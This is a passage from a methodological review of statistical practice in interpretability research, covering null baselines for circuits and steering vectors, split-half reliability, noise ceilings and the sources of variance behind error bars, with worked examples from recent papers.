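Shi and colleagues also ran three stricter tests. For equivalence, the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the prompts. For independence, the model's scores with the circuit removed should be unrelated to the full model's scores. For minimality, removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing one from an irrelevant path they had added.

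| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits programmed by hand | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| "Mary" | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The hand-programmed circuits have known answers, so the fact that they pass suggests that the tests work as intended. But passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test detected no problem, and with too few prompts it may miss one. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. The failures are more informative. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections from the later-year circuit, and about 20% from the "Mary" circuit, without making either less faithful.

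Researchers often argue that a circuit matters because the model fails when they remove it. Removing any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than removing random circuits from the rest of the model. But for "Mary" and the later year, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the whole model, which makes little sense if damage measures importance. The anomaly disappeared when Shi and colleagues replaced the removed activations with zeros instead of activations from an altered prompt. Papers therefore have to report what replaced the removed activations.

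Random circuits are also a weak null, because the published circuits came from a search and the random ones did not. A fairer null would repeat the search on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites exhaustive searches of toy networks that found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, even in random networks. Shi and colleagues' results support the claim that the published circuits are not arbitrary parts of the model, but they don't show that any of them is the only mechanism, or that a search would find nothing where there is no mechanism.

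### Matching a network to an algorithm

Some researchers go further and claim that a network implements a particular algorithm. In a causal abstraction analysis, they write down the algorithm's steps and fit an alignment map, which translates between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. For an algorithm that adds two numbers and then compares the sum with a third, the map would match the sum to the part of the activations that holds it. They then replace that part with its value from another input and check whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm's would if its sum were replaced in the same way.

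Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can be aligned with any algorithm if the alignment map can be as complicated as necessary. A sufficiently powerful map can compute the algorithm itself, much as a powerful probe can memorise random tags. The result covers networks with random weights, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists it among the methods that explain random networks.

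Most published analyses use linear maps, so the proof doesn't invalidate them. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity, so conclusions drawn from a linear map depend on the assumption that networks encode information linearly. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to choose how complicated a map should be if it doesn't have to be linear. The practical null is to fit the same class of map, with the same tuning, to networks with random weights. If the map predicts the effects of replacing activations equally well in those networks, the match is due more to the map than to the network. If a linear map succeeds on the trained network but fails on random ones, the result supports a narrower claim, that training produced a linear encoding that behaves like the algorithm's variables on the inputs tested.

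### Random directions for steering vectors

Pushing a model's activations hard enough in any direction will change what it writes. To show that a steering vector v does something specific, researchers compare it with random vectors of the same length (norm):

r = ‖v‖ g / ‖g‖

where each entry of g comes from a standard normal distribution. In a space with thousands of dimensions, r is almost certainly close to a right angle with v. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) used directions like this to test a vector that makes models decline to answer. In Qwen3-4B, the random directions had a cosine of about 0 ± 0.02 with it, and adding them caused no clear systematic change in how often the model abstained. The control used a single generation run, unlike the main experiments.

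Matching the norm controls for the size of the intervention but not for how much it disrupts the model. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) also uses two other nulls. The first is a steering vector computed after shuffling the labels of the example texts, which tests whether the procedure yields a useful direction without the right labels. The second is a random direction chosen to change the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector does. Across 109 steering settings, the real vectors had an average effect of 0.124 in the intended direction, compared with 0.001 for norm-matched random vectors. The other two nulls also stayed near zero. But in 27.5% of the settings, the real vector did not exceed the 97.5th percentile of its norm-matched null.

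Norm-matched directions are a poor null when researchers remove a direction instead of adding one. Removing a direction v of length 1 from an activation h means computing

h − (h·v)v

Removing a unit direction v from an activation h changes h by |h·v|. This is small for most random directions, so a random direction may appear harmless only because removing it hardly alters the network. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a direction that separates text from images is important for spatial reasoning. To address this problem, its controls also include directions whose removal takes away as much of the activations' energy (their squared length) as removing the real one. In one model, removing the real direction hurt spatial tasks by 15.2 percentage points more than logic tasks. For the energy-matched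 directions, the average difference was −1.9 points, with a spread of 3.6.

Beating random directions doesn't show what a steering vector controls. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) measured how steering changes a model's choice between answers, after subtracting the effect of norm-matched random vectors. The standardised effect was 4.94 with the original answer letters and zero when the researchers reversed them. A paper that tested only the original letters could report a large effect relative to a convincing random baseline and wrongly conclude that the vector controls the behaviour regardless of how the answers are labelled.

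Safety researchers also use directions as detectors, for example by scoring a model's replies along a "deception" direction. The right nulls for such a detector are those used for probes, such as shuffled labels or a random network. Random directions of equal norm are the wrong null, mainly because researchers fit the deception direction to labelled examples and don't fit the random ones. Matching the norm also has no effect on AUC, which depends only on how the detector ranks the replies, because making a direction longer doesn't change the ranking. A steering experiment can't replace this test, since a direction that changes whether a model lies may still be bad at recognising lies.

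### How many random directions to draw

With B random directions, the p-value can't fall below 1/(B + 1), so researchers need at least 19 directions to reach 0.05 and 99 to reach 0.01. Exceeding the 97.5th percentile amounts to a one-sided threshold of 0.025, which requires at least 39. *How Far Can You Steer?* used 20 and therefore calls that comparison descriptive.

| Paper | Random directions | Smallest possible p-value |
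|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Chameleon-7B | 101 | 0.0098 |
| Zhang and colleagues, several other models | 22 | 0.043 |
| *How Far Can You Steer?* | 20 per null | 0.048 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-A3B | 5 | 0.17 |
| *What Does Activation Steering Control?* | 5 | 0.17 |

Zhang and colleagues report that no random direction matched the real one in any of these models. This is strong evidence for the model tested with 101 random directions but weak evidence for the one tested with five, even though the five-direction model has the larger Z (48.8 against 12.2). The two Z values measure slightly different things. The standard deviation used to compute Z is also an estimate. With B random directions, its relative error is roughly 1/√(2(B − 1)) if the null scores follow a bell curve, or about 35% with five directions, 16% with 20 and 7% with 100. Zhang and colleagues warn against comparing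 Z between models, and they treat one value of 262.5 only as a pass because the random directions in that model hardly varied.

*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) tested a steering vector that makes a model use more analogies. The vector raised a quality score to 3.94, while random vectors of equal norm left it at about 3.22. The description of this control doesn't give the number of random vectors or the spread of their scores, so "about 3.22" could be the average of 100 vectors or the result of one. The papers discussed here all ran some kind of random control, so they don't show how often steering papers omit one.

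A hundred directions is a sensible default when generating text takes little compute. Researchers don't need to retrain the model, only to rerun the prompts with each vector. When a hundred would take too much compute, individual results for 20 directions are more useful than an average of five.

### A steering effect that shrinks

Random directions aren't always neutral. *Angular Steering* (2025), which controls behaviour by rotating activations within a plane, reports that rotation in a random plane had little or no effect in five of six models, which leaves one where it did. If random directions move the outcome, part of the steering effect may come from the push itself, and researchers need to subtract that part:

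net effect = (steered − unsteered) − average of (random − unsteered)

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered OLMo in both directions along a vector meant to raise or lower an outcome labelled SOCIAL in the model's stories, and used one random direction as a control. The experiment used 100 outputs per condition at each of six strengths. At strength 16, the random direction lowered the outcome by 6.58 percentage points (95% interval 1.92 to 11.16).

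| Comparison at strength 16 | Steering up | Steering down |
|---|---|---|
| Steered against unsteered | +17.1 points | −24.4 points |
| Random direction against unsteered | −6.6 points | −6.6 points |
| Steered against random direction | +23.7 points | −17.8 points |

The paper reports the lower two rows, and the top row is their sum. Compared with no steering, the vector appears to lower the outcome by 24.4 points. Subtracting the effect of the random direction reduces this to 17.8 points, so about a quarter of the apparent effect could come from disturbing the model. The same subtraction makes the upward effect larger, because steering up also offsets the drop seen with the random direction.

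The choice of comparison can also decide whether a result is significant. At strength 8, steering down passed the paper's corrected test against no steering, but steering up did not. Both passed against the random direction. An author who reported only the comparison with the random direction could claim control in both directions, even though steering up was not significantly different from no steering.

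Whether the subtraction is right depends on why the random direction had an effect. It is right if any push of that strength lowers the outcome by about 6.6 points. But this direction may happen to point somewhat away from social stories, in which case another would raise the outcome and the average over many would be near zero. Testing one direction can't distinguish these explanations, and the paper calls it a limited control. The interval of 1.92 to 11.16 can't distinguish them either, because it covers variation between outputs, not between directions. If random directions typically moved the outcome by 6.6 points either way, the average of 20 would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, small enough to distinguish a general 6.6-point drop from no average effect.

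## Split-half reliability: whether other data give the same result

A result can beat every null baseline and still depend on the particular prompts that produced it. A split-half test checks for this without new data. Researchers divide their data into two random halves, run the analysis on each half, and measure how well the two results agree.

### The procedure

Suppose researchers have 400 pairs of true and false statements and use them to compute a truth direction. The test has four steps:

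1. Split the pairs at random into two halves. Cases that aren't independent, such as prompts from one template, go into the same half.
2. Run the whole method on each half.
3. Compare the two results.
4. Repeat with many random splits. Report the mean agreement, its spread, the number of splits and the size of each half.

The conclusions a split-half test supports depend on what the researchers split. *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (Re Depaolini and Hasson, 2026) uses 25 people's ratings of how authentic AI-generated images look. It divides the people into groups of 12 and 13, twenty times, and correlates the groups' average ratings of each image. This tests whether other people would rate the same images similarly, but not whether the result would hold for other images.

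As in a null-baseline test, the whole method includes choices such as which layer to use. If researchers make these choices on all 400 pairs before splitting them, the halves will probably agree more closely than if they had made the choices separately on each half.

Every split reuses the same 400 pairs, so the spread in step 4 is not a confidence interval. Running a thousand splits instead of ten makes the average more stable but adds no evidence about other statements.

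How to compare the halves depends on the kind of result.

| Result | Measure of agreement | Value expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| A score for each attention head, latent or question | Correlation between the two lists of scores | 0 |
| A direction | Cosine similarity | 0 on average |
| A circuit, or a list of top features | Jaccard index | Above 0; depends on the size of the sets |
| A table of similarities between concepts | Correlation between the entries of the two tables | 0 |

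For directions, the spread of chance cosines around 0 matters too. Two random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions rarely have a cosine beyond ±0.03. But activations often vary mostly along a few directions, and then two directions computed from shuffled labels can have a much larger cosine. Repeating the test with shuffled labels shows how much agreement to expect by chance.

A probe can predict well even if its direction changes with the data. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) reports that sentiment remained predictable even where directions computed from different samples agreed only weakly. Agreement was highest for English, followed by Hausa and Yoruba. Activations probably carry the same information along many directions, so quite different directions can classify sentences about equally well. Such a result is evidence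 that a layer contains information about sentiment, but not that researchers have found "the sentiment direction".

### From half the data to all of it

A result from half of the cases is noisier than the one in the paper, so the agreement between halves understates how reliable the full analysis is. The Spearman–Brown formula, which comes from research on mental tests, corrects for this.

Suppose each attention head has a true effect, and each half of the data measures it with independent noise. Let T be the variance of the true effects across heads, and E the variance of the noise in one half. The halves have only the true effects in common, so the correlation between them is

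r = T / (T + E)

Averaging the two halves leaves T unchanged and cuts the noise variance to E/2. The reliability of the full dataset is therefore

T / (T + E/2) = 2r / (1 + r)

If the halves correlate at 0.60, the full dataset has a reliability of 1.20/1.60, or 0.75. The published scores should therefore correlate at 0.75 with scores from a new dataset of the same size.

The formula also shows how much data a study needs. With k times as much data as one half, the reliability is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). If r is 0.60, a reliability of 0.90 takes six halves, or three times the original dataset.

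The derivation assumes that the halves' errors are independent. If near-duplicates of the same prompt end up in both halves, r is too high, and the correction raises it further. A negative r, which can occur by chance when there is little signal, makes the formula meaningless. For example, −0.2 becomes −0.5. For cosines, the formula works only approximately, when the direction is an average, such as the difference between mean activations on polite and rude texts. The derivation doesn't justify using it for the Jaccard index, because set overlap doesn't divide into signal and noise. Researchers who want to know how overlap grows with more data have to measure it at several sample sizes.

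### How much two noisy measurements can agree

Noise also limits the correlation between two different measurements, for example the effects of the same prompts on two models. It adds to the variance of each measurement, but if the errors are independent it adds nothing to what they have in common. If A and B have reliabilities r_A and r_B, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r_A r_B)

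The true correlation can't exceed 1, so √(r_A r_B) is the noise ceiling. With reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.90, the observed correlation can be at most √0.72, or about 0.85. Dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling estimates the true one, so an observed correlation of 0.60 gives an estimate of about 0.71.

In the study of image ratings, the two groups' ratings correlated at 0.50, which the Spearman–Brown formula raises to 0.67. Even a perfect, noise-free model could therefore reach a correlation of only √0.67, or 0.82, with the average ratings. Real networks are noisy too. Re Depaolini and Hasson trained each kind of network ten times, and the predictions of different copies of one kind, Barlow Twins, correlated at 0.91. This lowers the maximum for Barlow Twins to 0.78. Its actual correlation with the ratings was 0.62, about 80% of that maximum.

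The reliabilities used to compute the ceiling have to be for the same amount of data as the observed correlation. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) compares the effect of each attention head with statistics that describe the head. Its observed correlations use the average of both halves, but its ceilings use the uncorrected agreement between halves, which makes them too low. If both measures have a half-sample reliability of 0.60, the uncorrected ceiling is 0.60 and the correct one is 0.75, so dividing an observed correlation of 0.45 by the ceiling gives 0.75 instead of 0.60. The paper acknowledges the mismatch and treats its adjusted values as a diagnostic.

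Low ceilings cause a worse problem, because dividing by a small ceiling magnifies the error along with the correlation. With a ceiling of 0.20, an observed correlation of 0.10 ± 0.08 becomes 0.50 ± 0.40, and that doesn't include the uncertainty in the ceiling. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* calls an effect unresolvable if its half-sample reliability is below 0.3. A small correlation with such an effect doesn't show that there is no relationship, since even a strong one would look weak. The exact cutoff is a convention, but having one is sensible.

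### Overlap expected by chance

Two sets of edges (connections between components) overlap somewhat even if both are random. If each set contains 100 edges out of 1,000, each edge in the first has a one-in-ten chance of being in the second, so the sets share about 10 edges. Together they contain about 190 different edges, so the Jaccard index is about 10/190, or 0.05. For sets of k edges out of N, the index is roughly k / (2N − k).

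Chance overlap depends on which edges count as candidates. With 10,000 candidates instead of 1,000, it falls from 0.05 to 0.005, so the same observed overlap is ten times larger relative to chance. Authors should therefore leave out of the candidates any edges that could never have made the list.

The Jaccard index also looks low compared with the share of edges in common. Two sets of 100 edges that share 67 have an index of 0.50.

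### Circuits from two halves of the data

Developers increasingly use language models as judges of other models' output. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for the circuits that produce ratings from 1 to 5. They used pairs of prompts with opposite correct ratings, such as a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence, and estimated how much each edge contributes to the difference between the model's two ratings.

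To test reliability, they randomly split the pairs into two halves ten times, ranked the edges separately on each half, and computed the Jaccard index of the two sets of top 100 edges. For each task they gave every model the same number of pairs, between 145 and 189, so each half had fewer than 100 pairs. The table gives the average overlap in per cent.

| Model | Grammar (CoLA) | Logical consistency (MNLI) | Similar meaning (STS-B) | Helpfulness (RewardBench) | Positive review (Yelp) |
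|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.6 | 61.7 | 75.2 | 43.5 | 59.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.4 | – | 77.1 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 | 43.3 | 77.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 34.9 | 64.8 | 77.2 | 25.6 | 22.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 33.6 | 30.7 | 58.9 | 28.7 | 34.3 |

The standard deviations across partitions range from 2.6 to 8.9 points. Random sets drawn from the edges that appeared in the experiments overlapped by 0.5% to 6.8%, so all 22 results are well above chance, but they differ greatly from one another. If both sets contain exactly 100 edges, they share about 87 at an overlap of 77.5% and about 37 at 22.4%. If a paper drew the Gemma-3-12B circuit for reviews from one such half, most of the edges in its diagram would change with the data.

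More data helped in that case. With 500 pairs instead of 145, the overlap rose from 22.4% to 46.5%. (Elsewhere the paper says that it had only 145 to 200 pairs for this task, so it is unclear where the 500 came from.)

Feldhus and colleagues interpret the low values for Gemma-3-27B as redundancy rather than instability. They suggest that the model has several equivalent pathways and that different halves of the data pick out different ones. As evidence, they report that components overlap more than edges do (65.4% compared with 33.6% for grammar). That is consistent with redundancy, but noisy edge scores within a stable group of components would produce the same pattern. Chance overlap is also probably higher for components, since there are fewer of them. A better test would check whether the circuit from each half reproduces the model's ratings on the other half. If both do, despite sharing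 few edges, the pathways are interchangeable.

The split also can't show whether a circuit depends on the wording of the prompt, because both halves use the same template. The researchers tested this by rewording the instructions. For Qwen2.5-7B on logical consistency, the top 200 edges before and after rewording overlapped by 74.9%, while those from two halves of the original data overlapped by 65% to 70%. They call the split-half figure a ceiling, but the overlap after rewording exceeds it, most likely because the rewording comparison used all the data and the same sentences both times. Renaming labels such as "Premise" and "Hypothesis" lowered the overlap by a further 10 to 25 points across the models and tasks tested.

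### Truth directions in fourteen models

In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) asks whether different models arrange their truth directions in the same way. He computed a separate truth direction for each of 33 kinds of fact, such as a country's official language or an athlete's position, in 14 small models from six families. Each model has its own activation space, so directions from different models can't be compared directly. He therefore computed the cosine between each pair of directions within each model, which gives 528 cosines per model, and correlated these cosines between models.

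He measured reliability with a variation on the split-half test, repeating the analysis four times per model with different random samples of 60 statement pairs for each kind of fact. Each repeat is as large as the original analysis, so the Spearman–Brown correction isn't needed. But unlike halves, random samples can share statements, which would make the reliability look higher.

Across all kinds of fact, reliabilities ranged from 0.586 to 0.871. With only the kinds on which the truth direction worked (an AUC above 0.6), they ranged from 0.764 to 0.917. The largest change was for OLMo-2-1B, from 0.586 to 0.905, although as few as 13 kinds of fact remained. If a model hasn't learned the facts, its "truth direction" for them is mostly noise and changes with every sample.

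Agreement was positive for all 91 pairs of models and significant for all but one. After division by the ceilings, it averaged 0.798 and ranged from 0.488 to 0.983. The ceilings are high, around 0.87, so the average before correction must have been roughly 0.7, and the correction is too small to create the result. The correction assumes that the models' errors are independent, which fails when two models see the same sentences. Vicidomini therefore compared models mainly across different samples. For one pair of models, using the same sample raised the agreement by 0.035.

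In the early layers of the same models, the average agreement between models was only 0.027, but reliability was also close to zero. For example, it was 0.059 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.088 for OLMo-2-1B, which gives a ceiling of 0.07. Dividing 0.027 by 0.07 would give a "corrected" agreement of almost 0.4, even though the 0.027 is probably noise. Some reliabilities were negative, in which case the ceiling may be undefined.

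An earlier version of the analysis, with only eight kinds of fact, failed the reliability test. The method finds each direction only up to its sign, so "more true" can point either way along it. Three of six new samples gave tables that correlated negatively with the original one (−0.42, −0.26 and −0.21). Reversing the flipped directions changed these correlations to 0.46, 0.59 and 0.73. The later version sets the signs by a rule stated in advance.

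### When models really do disagree

Reliability is just as important when two results don't match, because noise alone can make them look unrelated. In *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), Zhang, Koyejo and Yang placed about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words before benchmark questions. The average accuracy of the eight models usually changed little, but some questions became much harder and others much easier. The affected questions differed between models. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00 (95% interval −0.02 to 0.02).

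Each change was estimated from 20 answers without the extra words and 20 with them, so noise could have hidden a real similarity between models. To check this, the researchers split the answers to each question into two halves, calculated the change from each half, and correlated the two sets of changes across the questions. Over 200 random splits, the average correlation ranged from 0.60 to 0.87 for the eight models on MMLU-Pro. The Spearman–Brown formula, which corrects for using only half the answers, raises the lowest value to 0.75. Two models whose true changes were perfectly correlated would therefore show a correlation of at least 0.75, and a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as 0.22 or more. Noise therefore can't explain why the models' changes were unrelated to one another.

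The argument is weaker for the other benchmarks, where some corrected reliabilities are much lower, although Zhang and colleagues describe them as comparable. On the science benchmark GPQA, the half-sample correlations were 0.32 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.22 for gpt-oss-120b. The corrected values are about 0.48 and 0.36, which puts the ceiling on the observed correlation between the two models at 0.42. A true correlation of 0.30 would therefore appear as 0.13. With 190 questions, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.07, so this comparison could easily miss it.

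The most affected questions overlapped slightly more between models than expected by chance, even though the changes were uncorrelated. The 10% of MMLU-Pro questions that each model lost most on had an average Jaccard index of 0.09 between models (interval 0.08 to 0.11), against 0.05 by chance. In sets of 50, that is about eight shared questions instead of five. This may be because questions on which many models are uncertain have more room to move in either direction.

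Choosing questions with one half of the answers and measuring the drop in accuracy with the other half also prevents a common exaggeration. The questions with the largest drops will include some where the drop was partly bad luck, so measuring it on the same answers overstates the effect. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, accuracy on the worst-affected 10% of questions fell by 36.8 points when the same answers were used for both steps, but by 29.0 points with separate halves. Interpretability researchers have the same problem when they select the most active latents or the most important heads and report their scores from the same data.

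### The same mistake in both halves

A reliable result can still be wrong, because a method that makes a systematic mistake will make it in both halves. For example, truth probes trained on two halves of a set of affirmative statements would have nearly the same direction (cosine close to 1), and both would fail on negated sentences for the reason Bürger and colleagues explained.

Of the six networks that predicted image ratings, Re Depaolini and Hasson call ResNet152 "consistently inaccurate". It had the largest prediction error, although its reliability across retrainings was 0.91, level with Barlow Twins.

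For circuits, agreement between halves does not reliably show whether the circuit explains the model's behaviour. The 12B and 27B Gemma models had similar overlaps on helpfulness, 25.6% and 28.7%. Restoring five edges in the 27B model recovered nearly all of the difference between good and bad answers, but recovery in the 12B model stayed near zero even with hundreds of edges. Feldhus and colleagues warn against reading the overlap as a measure of a circuit's quality.

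Methods can also give repeatable results on networks that have learned nothing. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on random networks and found latents for single words, and another sample of text containing those words would probably produce similar latents. Some saliency maps outline objects whatever the network's weights are, so they would agree perfectly between halves. Researchers need to run the split-half test on the null networks as well. If circuits from two halves overlap by 70% in both the trained network and random ones, the agreement may come entirely from the network's design and the prompts. The evidence for a learned circuit then has to come from another measure, such as faithfulness, on which the trained network scores higher than the random ones.

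## Variance: which sources an error bar covers

A split-half test measures how much a result changes with the data. Papers usually report variation with a "±", but the number after an unlabelled "±" could be a standard deviation, a standard error or the half-width of a confidence interval. Suppose researchers train a probe five times with different random seeds, and the accuracies average 87%. If the standard deviation, which describes the spread of single runs, is 3 points, they could report "87% ± 3". For the same runs, they could report "± 1.3", the standard error (3/√5), which describes the uncertainty in the average. They could also report "± 3.7", the 95% confidence interval for the average, which is 2.78 standard errors either way. The multiplier is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

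The label matters when readers compare two methods that score, say, 87 ± 3 and 83 ± 3. If the 3 is a standard error, the 4-point gap has a standard error of 4.2 and could easily be due to chance. If the 3 is a standard deviation over 100 runs of each method, the gap has a standard error of 0.4 and is far too large to attribute to chance.

The standard deviation across bootstrap resamples is already an estimate of the standard error. Dividing it by the square root of the number of resamples is a mistake, because authors could then make the error bar as short as they like by running more resamples, without collecting any more data.

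Van der Ben and colleagues report how similar the descriptions of an SAE feature are when the example texts change, and they label the figures as a mean and a standard deviation. For 239 features of Pythia-160M, the mean similarity is 0.892 with a standard deviation of 0.036. The standard error would be about 0.002, so without the label, a reader could mistake one for the other and be wrong by a factor of 15.

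### Sources of variation

A correctly labelled standard error still covers only what the researchers repeated.

| What could have been different | Repetition that measures it |
|---|---|
| The prompts | Bootstrap the prompts, or whole templates, or collect a new set |
| The wording | Paraphrase the same prompts |
| The model's training seed | Repeat the analysis on models trained from other seeds |
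| The seed of the probe or SAE | Retrain it on the same activations |
| The settings of the analysis | Rerun it with each reasonable setting |
| The activations used as replacements in patching | Use other altered prompts or other amounts of noise |
| The token at which researchers switch off a latent | Measure at several tokens |
| The texts and language models behind an interpretability score | Draw new texts, or swap the language model |
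| The model's sampled replies | Generate several replies to each prompt |

If the sources are independent, their variances add up:

total standard error = √(SE_prompts² + SE_seeds² + …)

For the lie-detection probe of Bürger and colleagues, the 1.5 points from the training sample and the 2.4 from the test set combine to about 2.8.

Collecting more data of one kind reduces only one term of the variance. Suppose the test prompts contribute 2 points of error and the choice of seed contributes 3, for a total of 3.6. Ten times as many prompts would cut the first contribution to about 0.6 but the total only to 3.1. If researchers train one probe and report "± 2", they leave out the larger source of error, unless their claim is only about that probe.

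### Circuits from resampled prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits change when the data or the settings change. They used three tasks: supplying the name "Mary", completing a later year, and choosing a verb that agrees with its noun in number. They tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version.

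For the bootstrap, the study drew 100 datasets with replacement, repeated the whole circuit search on each, and computed the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits. It also tested new datasets and paraphrased versions of the prompts. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| What changed | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
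| Bootstrap resample | 0.561 | 44% |
| New dataset for the same task | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits with the same number of edges and an index of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. A hundred circuits form 4,950 pairs, but each circuit appears in 99 of them, so dividing the spread of the indices by √4,950 would not give a valid standard error.

The three averages cover different cases because the researchers did not paraphrase the verb prompts. Five combinations of model and task appear in all three conditions. For those five, the average index is 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases, and the circuit errors are 38%, 16% and 15%, respectively.

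Méloux and colleagues suggest that the choice of edges is sensitive to sampling noise, while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the kind of prompt. The comparison only weakly supports this. The bootstrap is designed to imitate new data, so two bootstrap resamples should differ about as much as two new datasets of the same size from the same source. Repeating some prompts and dropping others should also leave the average circuit error roughly unchanged, but for Llama-3.2-1B on the "Mary" task it was 66% under the bootstrap and 15% with new datasets. The datasets in the two conditions probably differed in size or content as well, so the gap between 0.561 and 0.790 can't be attributed to resampling alone.

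The bootstrap figures are still informative by themselves. They range from 0.33, for the instruction-trained Llama on later years, to 1.00, for GPT-2 small on verbs, where every resample gave the same circuit. GPT-2 small's "Mary" circuits averaged 0.67. Those from the two Llama models averaged 0.39 and 0.34, but they disagreed with the full model on about two thirds of prompts, so their instability is weak evidence about circuits that work. The Llama models' later-year circuits are better evidence, because they disagreed with the full model on only 21% of prompts and still averaged 0.42 and 0.33.

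### From small changes in scores to different circuits

To build a circuit, researchers score every edge on every prompt by how much patching it changes the model's output. They then average the scores over the prompts and keep the edges with the highest averages.

Méloux and colleagues calculated edge scores exactly for GPT-2 small. For a typical edge, the standard deviation across prompts was about half the mean. Exact calculation takes too much compute for larger models, so most researchers estimate the scores from gradients. With one common estimate, edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

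Averaging removes much of this variation. If the standard deviation equals the mean, 100 independent prompts give an average with a standard error of 10% of the mean. The selected edges can still vary, because the last step turns each average into a yes or a no. Suppose a circuit is limited to 20 edges. Ten edges score far above the cutoff, and the other ten places are filled from 20 edges with nearly equal scores. Every repetition selects the same ten strong edges and a more or less random half of the others. Two repetitions then share about 15 of 25 different edges, a Jaccard index of 0.6, even if no average score moved by more than a few per cent. If the search also requires the edges to form connected paths, losing one edge can remove others that depended on it.

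Search settings can matter even more than the prompts. For the instruction-trained Llama, Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of score estimate, averaging method and replacement activation, and compared each resulting circuit with the median circuit, the most central of the seven. On the "Mary" task, one combination gave a nine-edge circuit that shared only one edge with the six-edge median circuit, for a Jaccard index of 1/14, or 0.071.

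The lowest index for later years was 0.086, between a ten-edge circuit and a 28-edge median circuit that shared three edges. The index is low partly because the circuits differ in size, since it would be only 0.36 even if the larger circuit contained all ten edges of the smaller one. But their circuit errors were 20% and 19%, so two largely different circuits matched the model's answers about equally well. For verbs, the choice of settings mattered less, and no index was below 0.53.

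The search does favor some edges, though. In a further experiment on later years, the researchers varied many settings at once and collected 330 circuits from GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit. Four appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, according to the paper's list of the most common edges (a caption gives seven). Unlike a single diagram, a table giving the share of repetitions that contain each edge would show readers which parts of a circuit they can rely on.

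All these results come from one family of search methods and three simple language tasks. Most circuit searches include the yes-or-no step, so other methods are likely to have the same weakness, but how severe it is in each would have to be tested.

### Interpretability scores for the same feature

Van der Ben and colleagues tested how much an automated interpretability score depends on four choices in producing it. They varied each one for SAEs on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, usually with about 250 features per experiment:

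- Corpus: the collection of texts. They used two general web collections (the Pile and C4), Wikipedia and computer code.
- Draw: which ten texts the language model sees, picked at random from the 100 that activate the feature most. They made five draws.
- Explainer: the language model that writes the description, either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini.
- Paraphrase: the wording of the description. They compared the original with three rewordings.

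They tested four scores. In simulation, a language model predicts the feature's activity from its description, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Detection measures how well the model separates texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. In fuzzing, the model judges whether marked words fit the description. Purity measures whether the texts that activate the feature most are the ones that express the described concept.

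To measure reliability, they used the intraclass correlation:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Here σ²_between is the variance between features, and σ²_within is the variance between repeated scores of the same feature. This is the same ρ as in the design effect, with features in place of templates. A high value is desirable here, unlike for prompts, because repeated scores of one feature should agree. Estimates can fall slightly below 0 by chance.

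Each cell gives the value for Pythia, then Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

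Rewording the description hardly changed the simulation and detection scores, but new example texts changed them drastically. One Pythia feature received nearly the same description in all five draws, always about algebraic equations, yet its simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

In the simulation results, the average score over 239 features changed greatly from draw to draw, and in almost the same way for both models. This is puzzling because averaging over that many features should nearly cancel out random variation between draws.

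| Average simulation score | Draw 0 | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

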